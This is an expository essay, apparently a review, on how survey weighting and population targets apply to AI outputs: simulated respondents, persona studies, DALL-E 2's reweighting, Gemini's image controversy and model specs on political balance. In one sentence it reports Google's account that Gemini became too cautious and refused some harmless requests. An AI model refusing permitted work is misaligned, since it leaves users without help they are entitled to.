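A population-level target should be judged by the model's sampled answers, because those are what users receive. A model that writes "60% in favour" and then argues against the proposal in nine conversations out of ten has not met a 60% target. A developer could pass the stated percentages to a random number generator and tell the model which answer to give, which Meister and colleagues think may be fruitful. Liu and colleagues instead average the two distributions, with a weight chosen so that the most likely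 answer is usually the one the model would give. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised agreement on the most likely answer from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model better but does not change its outputs.

### Option order and wording

Song and Hong cite evidence that models' survey answers are sensitive to the order and labels of the options. The probabilities a model assigns to option letters are especially prone to this problem, since the model may favour the letter A whichever answer it stands for.

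Suppose a model says yes 70% of the time when "yes" is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. Its average is 60%, and each order gives a result 10 points away from that. If 60% of the public say yes, a researcher who tried only one order would report a 10-point error. If the public figure were 70%, a researcher who tried only the first order would report a perfect match. Option order also affects people's answers, so pollsters often rotate the options between respondents.

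*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the results were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak for subgroups. So a small difference between two models, each tested with one prompt, is poor evidence that one of them represents people better.

### Whether opinions vary together

All of these comparisons take one question at a time. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's answers to different questions also correlate with each other as people's do.

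One study tested two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, represent ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. One way was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the same model, each trained on posts from a Reddit forum where members of one group answer questions. Every version answered each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

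On single questions, the fine-tuned models came closer to the human answers than the unmodified model did for all ten groups, and closer than persona prompts did for eight. Their answers were also more varied, often more varied than real people's. Persona prompts made the answers less varied and often reduced them to a single option.

To compare the patterns, Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each of the 175 questions with ordered options. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two averages across the ten groups, which gave 15,225 correlations for the human data and the same number for each method. They measured how well each method's correlations matched the human ones, and did the same for 12 broad topics.

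| | Agreement with the human pattern, questions | Typical error in a correlation, questions | Agreement with the human pattern, topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 |
| Human data, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human data against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

Both methods were far closer to shuffled data than to real data, and the one that matched single questions better had the worse pattern. (It did have a slightly smaller typical error at the level of questions, so the ranking is not completely clear-cut.)

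These correlations are between group averages, not individual people's answers, so a model that matched every group's answers exactly would score perfectly. The two measures can disagree only because both methods are still some way from an exact match, and each measure responds to different errors. Suppose 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives support a policy. A model that puts these figures at 58% and 62% misses each by 12 points but reverses the order of the groups. Another that puts them at 90% and 70% misses each by 20 points but gets the difference between the groups right.

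Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's groups diverged because each has separately trained parameters, while persona prompts all use one model. That would produce errors of the first kind. This explanation is still a guess, and the experiment covers only one small model and one set of fine-tuned versions.

These errors matter for weighting because raking preserves the odds ratios it starts with. If the two groups are the same size, the first model's overall support is 60%, which is correct, so raking to the overall figure changes nothing and the groups stay reversed. The second model's overall support is 80%. Raking it down to 60% gives 76% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, each about 6 points off, so the second model is better after weighting even though it looked worse before. In a simulated sample, the starting association between group and support comes from the model,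 and the figures in the table are a reason not to trust that association.

The problem is worse within a group, because each of the 500 answers was a separate draw and no simulated person answered two questions. Suppose half of a group supports each of two policies, and 40% support both. Pairing independent draws would give 25% who support both, even though the figure for each policy would be exactly right. Raking to those two figures would not change the 25%. Williams and colleagues propose having the model answer the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers as context, so that researchers can study associations between individual answers.

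### Answers that follow the persona too closely

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared model answers with those of individual respondents. They took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and wrote a persona for each from 31 of that person's answers: country, nine facts such as age and education, and 21 statements about personal values. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, and compared the answers with the real person's.

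They used a regression to measure how much of the variation in answers the 31 attributes could predict.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 19.2% | 69.5% | 73.1% |
| The same, with survey weights | 17.9% | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Total variance, relative to people | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 15 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

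People with the same profile disagree about most things, but the models gave each persona an answer close to the typical one for its profile. Random error in people's answers explains some of this gap, but probably not much. If half of the variation in people's answers were noise, their profiles would still explain only 38% of the rest. Repeated runs also restored little of the missing disagreement. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as the same persona, the variation between runs was 12% of the variation among people that the persona doesn't explain.

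The last row of the table measures associations between the questions. The measure has the same form as Kish's effective sample size and would be 15 if the questions were all unrelated. Its values imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among people and between 0.36 and 0.38 for the models. The associations are therefore too strong in these simulated individuals, and raking would preserve them, as it would the wrong associations in the previous study's simulated groups.

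The models' answers also depended on different parts of the persona than people's answers did. Country accounted for 32% of what the persona could predict about people's answers, but only 14% for Gemini's and 9% for GPT-5-mini's. Personal values accounted for 37% for people, 53% for Gemini and 70% for GPT-5-mini. The models relied most on whichever value sounded most like the question. For worry about climate change, a single item on caring for nature accounted for 70% of what the persona could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers.

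This may explain an apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues, who reported that models often expressed the same viewpoint whatever the person's demographics. Their profiles contained basic facts such as sex, education and religion, but no list of values. Even when profiles included values, answers to some questions varied little between personas. Asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of personas, against 33% of real people. A fifth of real people were not interested at all, but almost none of the personas were.

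Parts of this design could inflate the result. The values came last in the prompt, just before the question, and the options always appeared in the same order. Gemini ran at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its answers, but GPT-5-mini ran at its normal setting and followed the persona even more closely. An order effect common to every persona could shift the answers or bunch them together but wouldn't make them follow the persona.

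Why did survey weights change so little? The variance of the answers $Y$ has two parts, where $X$ is the persona:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first part is disagreement between different kinds of people, and the second is disagreement among people of the same kind. Weights based on $X$ change how much each kind of person counts, but they can't create disagreement within a kind if the model has produced hardly any. Suchecki and Florès gave each simulated answer the weight of the matching respondent, so both sides of the comparison shifted in the same way.

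Weighting can even make a simulation less accurate. Suppose 60% of people in group A and 40% in group B support a law, but the model answers yes for everyone in group A and no for everyone in group B. With equal numbers from each group, support is 50% among both real and simulated respondents. If both samples are then correctly weighted to a population that is 70% group A, real support becomes 54% and simulated support 70%.

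### Weighting simulated populations

The cell weights in that example are easy to calculate because the sample contains many people of both kinds. Studies of larger simulated populations differ greatly in how much weighting their samples needed.

Song and Hong's million Korean personas needed very little adjustment. The largest possible error in any group's share was 0.56 percentage points against one set of official statistics and 1.81 against another. The two sets differ in both date and definition of the population, and either difference alone can change the result. Against the resident register, the error ranged from 0.75 to 2.22 points across 19 different months. Against statistics from October and November 2024, it was 0.56 points for Korean nationals in the census, 0.83 for the resident register and 1.42 for a census count that included foreign residents.

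The personas stayed the same, but the population register moved by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice the smallest gap between the register and the personas. Compared with the April 2026 register, the personas seemed to have too few people over 70, but this shortage almost disappears against the January 2025 register. Anyone who adjusted the persona generator based on the later comparison would have been correcting for changes in the population since January 2025.

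Raking the personas to the April 2026 register reduced the gap to 0.73 points, and the weights stayed between 0.91 and 1.09. The design effect was 1.0017, so a million weighted personas gave about the same precision as 998,000 unweighted ones. The remaining gap comes from associations between sex, age and province that the three margins don't determine. Weighting each of the 204 cells separately removed it, which was possible because no cell was empty. Using single years of age instead of age groups gives 2,754 cells, and full post-stratification is no longer possible because 25 of them are empty.

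The raking by Degli Esposti that left an effective size of 1.2% started from random profiles drawn evenly across every category of every attribute, so rare categories had as many people as common ones. The Korean personas, by contrast, had been built from population statistics. His effective size corresponds to a design effect of 87. Fifteen independent attributes would produce that if each contributed a factor of 1.35, which is roughly the design effect of reweighting one feature from 50% to 80%.

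A second set of tests, on artificial data with targets for combinations of three attributes, shows how the loss grows:

| Attributes | Effective size after raking | Average error in the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 3.1% | 0 |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 40 | 0.12% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 0.12% | 6.5% |

With up to 30 attributes, a user who checked only the targets would see a perfect fit. Degli Esposti's alternative, which generates new people, kept errors below 2% throughout.

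However, it could not supply missing associations. In one test on the Italian benchmark, he fitted both methods to tables of one and two attributes, then checked them against three tables of three attributes that neither had used. Raking was off by 14–35% on average and the alternative by 17–35%. This similarity is expected in theory because evenly drawn profiles have no associations beyond chance. Raking therefore adds only the associations that the targets require, and the alternative is designed to do the same.

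### Weights on predicted group answers

Unlike those two studies, *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked the simulated people questions. It found that population weights made the results slightly worse.

Their method starts with a survey question and a country. A language model picks the relevant attributes, always including age and sex, and the program lists every combination of them. Each combination gets a weight equal to the product of its attributes' population shares. In a country where half of the people are women and 40% have a degree, women with a degree would get a weight of 20%, even if their true share were different. A model then removes implausible combinations, writes a persona for each remaining group and gives that persona several different perspectives on the question. Another model predicts an answer distribution for each perspective, and the program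 averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tried three ways of averaging across groups. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers in GlobalOpinionQA, and the result of asking each model about the country directly.

| | Asked directly | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
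| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

Equal weights did better than population weights for every model, by 0.5% to 3%. Inverse weights, meant to favour small groups, gave almost the same scores as equal weights because each group's weight was proportional to 1 minus its population share. With about 32 groups per question and country, most shares were small, so nearly all of these weights were close to equal.

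In post-stratification, population weights are right as long as the answers in each cell are right. Here the cells contained predictions, and Wu and colleagues found larger errors in the groups with larger weights, especially in poorer countries. Population weights therefore gave less accurate predictions more influence. Wu and colleagues don't know why the larger groups had larger errors.

Two problems with the weights probably also contributed. The weights are wrong wherever attributes are associated, as age and education are in most countries. Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of groups, so fewer of the errors average out. That loss should matter more here than usual, because the method reads letter probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. Each prediction therefore puts most of its probability on one answer, and nearly all of the spread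 in the final distribution has to come from differences between perspectives and groups.

The perspectives used in each cell mattered far more than the cell weights. When Wu and colleagues used one perspective per group instead of several, the distance for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.211 to 0.314 in the countries where they could check individual groups, and it rose almost as steeply within those groups. Part of the gain from using several perspectives might come simply from flatter answer distributions. But where more than 60% of people had given the same answer, the predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of other methods, so the added disagreement seems to have appeared mainly on questions where people disagree.

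## Deployed systems and the choice of target

Suh, Meister and the other researchers who compared models with surveys could take their targets from the surveys. A company that releases a product has to choose its own target, and that target has to work for requests that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI and Google both tried to set such a target for pictures of people.

### DALL-E 2 and its two targets

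OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI first filtered out violent and sexual images, which worsened an existing imbalance between men and women, according to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. When asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered images drew more men than women, while one trained on the filtered images drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

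OpenAI's remedy was much like a pollster's correction for nonresponse. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, and gave each remaining image the weight

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, dogs make up a third of what remains. The formula gives each dog a weight of 0.50/0.33 = 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.50/0.67 = 0.75. These are the post-stratification weights. On the real data, weighting brought "man" and "woman" back to within 1% of their original frequencies.

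The classifier has to be fairly crude. If it learned exactly which images the filters remove, it would give every surviving image the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that picked up broad categories. Likewise, a survey cell is useful for weighting only if it contains both respondents and nonrespondents. Pollsters also need the two groups to resemble each other, whereas OpenAI wanted the surviving pictures of women to stand in for the removed ones without being sexual or violent.

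These weights aimed at the unfiltered internet data, male chief executives included. (For the next version, OpenAI also worked on the cause. It loosened the broad filters, which reduced the bias against generating women, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.)

In July 2022 OpenAI added a second target, the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that applies when a prompt mentions a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. A spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such prompts "with weights based on the world's population". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that users had already worked out that the system was adding words to prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign, ending the prompt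 where the sign's words should have gone, and got a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK".

This method resembles a quota sample more than a weighted one. The system picks a group $g$ with its target probability $t_g$ and then asks the model for a picture of someone in that group:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_g t_g \; p_0(y \mid x, g)$$

Post-stratifying the model's ordinary pictures would give nearly the same formula, but $p_0(y \mid x, g)$ would then describe the women the model draws when a user asks for "a firefighter" rather than "a female firefighter". The two could differ if naming the group brings out a stereotype. However, the prompt method avoids extreme weights and empty cells, because a model that draws one woman in every thousand firefighters can still draw a woman when asked.

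OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after it introduced the technique. At most one user in 12 can have said so before, since the later share can't exceed 100%. The increase doesn't show that the mix of people in the images matched the world's population, because a system that overshot its target could have scored just as well. OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the technique, and Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that this secrecy makes such models hard for the public to assess.

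### Gemini and the prompts that should not show a range

Google released a feature for generating images of people in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and disabled it on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got racially diverse groups, and that requests for figures like America's Founding Fathers produced people who weren't white.

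The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. That tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

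Google's account describes a reasonable target applied to the wrong prompts. A target share belongs to a prompt, just as a population total belongs to a population, and prompts about people differ in what they leave open:

| Request | What settles who appears | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Nothing in the request | A share across many pictures |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | The user | Every picture must comply |
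| The Founding Fathers | The historical record | Every picture must comply |
| Lawyers in an American office in 1950 | The historical record, but only as a proportion | A share, though not today's |

The first two examples are Raghavan's. The last is harder because any single picture could include a woman without being wrong, but a batch in which half the lawyers were women would be wrong. A rule that looked only for words about race or gender would also treat "the Founding Fathers" as leaving both open. OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2 also required the prompt to describe a generic person, so the system had to recognise when a prompt did that.

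A large weight is a good reason for someone to look at the prompt, but it can't show whether the model or the target is wrong. Suppose a base model shows a soldier who isn't white in one of every 200 pictures of the German army in 1943, and the developer's target is 50%. Each such picture then needs a weight of 100, which a survey statistician would question. A model that drew one woman in every 200 firefighters would need the same weight to reach a 50% target, but in that case the developer may well want the change.

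A system that sorts prompts automatically will also make mistakes. Suppose historical facts determine who should appear in 2% of requests, and the system recognises 95% of those. It then applies the wrong target to one request in a thousand. This barely affects the overall shares, but over a million requests it could produce up to a thousand pictures like the ones that embarrassed Google. People judged Gemini by single pictures, although its designers had been thinking about the range of people it showed.

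In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) wrote two months later that attempts to reduce bias had backfired, with some tools still failing to show diverse people and others adding them where they didn't belong. They left open whether changing prompts would be enough or developers would have to fix the training data. Better training data would help with the firefighters, but the developer would still have to decide which prompts should produce a range of people.

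### What developers say about contested questions

Leading developers have mostly declined to set target shares for political opinions. OpenAI publishes the rules for its GPT models in a document called the Model Spec, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values in that version include honesty and "human agency", which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

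The 2025 version had more specific rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists them, including one to assume an objective point of view and another to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. On taxation, for instance, the model should give arguments for and against without a built-in stance (Maginative, *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*). Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promised never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

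By default, these rules aim for neutrality by having the model cover a range of views in one reply. Users can also steer the model by asking for the case for one side. None of the rules requires the model to present each position in proportion to the share of the public that holds it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is similar. It says the models should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer political opinions, much as professionals do when they deal with the public.

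OpenAI also measures political bias in single replies. The news analysis *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that the company's 2025 paper on the subject never defines bias. OpenAI instead checks whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side of an issue.

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment work used public input to check the rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI compared people's rankings of model responses with those of a model told to apply the Spec, and found that the two largely agreed. This agreement is limited support for the Spec because the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences. OpenAI thinks this training probably influenced how the model read the rules, so some agreement would be expected whatever the Spec said. Broad agreement can also occur when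 the same minority disagrees with every ranking. OpenAI wrote that its earlier pilot studies, with about 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

A published rule is a target that models can miss. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. In an audit of 16 models, *SpecEval* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules. The OpenAI models in the audit, which are now old, did better on presenting varied political opinions than on avoiding political manipulation.

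In a newer test, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. Neither result matches the national vote, which splits roughly in half between the parties, and the picks often went against local opinion too. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI replied that the test used its interface for developers and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That may be true, and the prompt does forbid the balanced reply that OpenAI's rules call for. Still, a model can follow those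 rules in its ordinary replies and favor one party almost every time it is forced to choose.

### Arguments about matching

Convovo's test also shows why few people would want a chatbot to match the electorate. A model that named each candidate in proportion to local support would be representative, but it would advise each voter to choose a candidate picked at random.

The objection to matching is that each user gets one answer and never sees the distribution. Take the question about car-free streets, where residents split 50%, 30% and 20%. If each reply takes one position in those proportions, a fifth of users hear only the case for keeping things as they are, with no sign that their neighbours heard something else. Two users' replies would take different positions 62% of the time. Defenders of matching can answer that the usual alternative, always giving the most common answer, is worse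 because everyone gets the same reply and half of the residents disagree with it.

A written reply to a political question can set out several positions and say how many people hold each. A picture of one lawyer has to show a particular person, so an image generator's pictures of lawyers will contain some share of each group, whether or not anyone chose those shares. The same is true of characters in short stories and simulated survey respondents. Matching is therefore most defensible where a single output can't show the population's range. Developers' policies on political questions deal mainly with outputs that can present several views at once.

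A second dispute concerns false beliefs. If 15% of a population thinks a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, a model that mirrored the population would tell roughly one user in seven that the dose is safe. The natural response is to match the population only on questions that have no factual answer. Someone must then decide which questions qualify, and that decision depends on the model's purpose as well as the question. A researcher predicting the results of a health survey, for example, needs the model to give the wrong answer about the dose 15% of the time.

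Proportional shares also mean that users rarely see small groups. If a group is 1% of the population, a user who asks for 20 pictures of people has an 82% chance of seeing nobody from it. Matching still represents the group better than ordinary preference tuning, which can push a minority's share close to zero, but a developer might reasonably want more than 1%. Survey practice gives no reason against this. Pew invites extra people from some neighbourhoods and then weights their responses back down because it wants an accurate estimate for the whole country. A set of pictures isn't an estimate of anything, so a developer who shows more of a small group doesn't need to reduce its share again.

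For political answers, there is a proposal that removes group size from the calculation. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests that an answer on a controversial topic should have the approval of as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on both. Approval here means that people think the answer fairly includes their perspective. Suppose the sides make up 70% and 30% of the population:

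| | Approval on the larger side | Approval on the smaller side | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Answer B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A reward model trained on representative raters would favour A, and Stray's rule favours B. The rule is an unusual population-level target because it concerns many people's judgements of one output, not the mix of outputs. It compares rates within each side, so having too many raters from one side does no harm, but the raters on each side must resemble the rest of that side. Someone also has to decide what the sides are, which is easy for an election and much harder for, say, farming policy.

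Finally, every target involves a choice, although defenders of population shares sometimes present them as neutral and any departure as the developer's politics. Smith and colleagues chose parity for their fictional lawyers. Copying the real profession's 41% would have meant choosing a country, a year and the profession's present state, and leaving the base model at 18% would have meant choosing whatever its training produced. OpenAI's target for "CEO" is also a choice, since it copies the world population rather than actual chief executives. This is no reason to prefer any of these targets, but it is a reason to state which one a product uses.

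Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the change to DALL-E 2 was a sticking plaster that makes the system look less biased while the culture behind the data stays the same. Every method described here has the same limit. Pollsters use weights to correct a survey and don't expect them to change the public.

### Why anyone wants representative raters

Developers who recruit or weight raters to match a population rarely explain why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have, and the reason for matching is different for each.

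Under what he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model tuned with human feedback, that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't know about the world or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters' judgement counts because of who they are. A representative group chosen at random acts as a small legislature, and developers agree to be bound by its decisions even when they disagree.

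| Role of the raters | Who should rate | What population weights would do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Move the model away from its goal |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Little, since knowledge isn't spread in proportion to numbers |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community | Correct the pool's make-up, as in a poll |
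| Authority | A random, representative group | Correct each group's influence, but not who had the chance to take part |

The last column is an inference from survey practice. But Coyne does say that diversity matters more than proportion for evidence about facts such as harm, because people in an unusual position may notice harms that others miss. One such person may be enough, whatever their group's share of the population.

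The last two rows help with a puzzle from the experiment with PRISM's raters, where survey theory gave no reason to prefer the small panel to the weighted pool. If the raters are evidence about public opinion, that settles it. If they are supposed to have authority, a lottery has a value that precision doesn't measure, because it gives people a chance of being chosen. A weight of 5 gives one volunteer the influence of five people who were never asked. (By this standard PRISM's panel would fall short as well, because its lottery covered only people who had already joined the study.)

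Coyne mainly warns about pipelines that mix the roles. Suppose 60% of every demographic group finds a song lyric offensive, the designers agree, and the developer dismisses raters who don't. All the remaining raters then find the lyric offensive. Weighting them to the census would make the pool match the country's demographics, but the views of the other 40% would still be missing, because demographic weights can't correct for excluding one side of a disagreement within each group. A developer who then advertised the ratings as the public's view would be doing what Coyne calls misattribution, shifting responsibility to the public while keeping control.

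He recommends separate procedures for different qualities. Style can follow the designers' taste, factual accuracy calls for knowledgeable raters, and offensiveness calls for evidence of community standards, which should enter training as percentages rather than as a majority verdict. For political controversy, the question is who has the authority to decide. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, and would have the public decide only whether the model should engage with the question.

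The weak point is the source of the raters' authority. Nobody votes for them, and Coyne concedes that their only claim to authority is that they are representative. The developer also picks the questions, writes the instructions and can choose to ignore the raters. Coyne answers that governments create independent agencies in a similar way, but laws usually make it hard for a government to ignore its agency, and a developer faces no such constraint unless it binds itself publicly. His case for extension in matters of style is stronger, partly because responsibility then stays with the company.

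### Users, citizens or the world

A survey statistician can't calculate a single weight without a list of totals, and each total belongs to a stated population on a stated date. Song and Hong's Korean personas fitted one official count better than another, so even a small change of definition matters. For a product used in many countries, the choice of population can reverse the answer. Take an invented policy question and a service with users in three countries, which for simplicity make up the whole world:

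| Country | Adults who support the policy | Share of the service's users | Share of the world's adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 60% |

If the target population is the citizens of country A, where the company has its offices, support is 30%. Weighting the countries by their share of users gives 49%, and weighting them by adult population gives 70.5%. A model that matched any one of these figures exactly would miss each of the others by at least 19 percentage points.

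The figure for users also depends on the assumption that users think like other people in their country. If the service's users in country A are younger than average and 44% of them support the policy, overall support among users rises to 56%, turning a minority into a majority. The user population is also unstable, because people who dislike a model's answers may leave, which moves the target towards the views of those who stay.

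A country's citizens make more sense as the population for questions that the country decides for itself. But the model then needs a different target for each country, as well as the user's location. The world population is the natural choice if a company wants a single target, but the results can look strange locally. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so OpenAI's 2022 rule, taken literally, would make more than a third of firefighters look Indian or Chinese when the prompt doesn't specify race, even for a user in Norway.

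A target has to define the quantity being measured as well as the population. A target of 50% women could mean that half the people in the pictures are women or that half the pictures include a woman, and these can differ when pictures show groups. For opinions, the target is itself an estimate, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A poll of 1,000 people can easily be three points off, so a model that matches the poll's figure to a tenth of a point is matching its chance error.

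Few descriptions of deployed systems would meet a survey organisation's standard:

| | Population | Date | Quantity | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, training weights | OpenAI's images before filtering | When OpenAI collected them | Broad types of image, as judged by a classifier | All remaining training images |
| DALL-E 2, added words | The world | Not stated | Race and gender, with no published categories or shares | Generic people of unspecified race or gender |
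| Gemini, February 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | "A range of people" | Too many prompts, by Google's own account |
| Korean personas, one of several checks | Korean nationals in the census | 2024 | Shares of 204 cells by sex, age group and province | One million persona records |

The first row is nearly complete because OpenAI needed a definite target to calculate the weights. Google could tune towards "a range" without writing down a share, and outsiders have no figure for checking whether the result was too narrow or too wide. If Google had been required to fill in the last column before release, someone would have had to ask which prompts the range was for.
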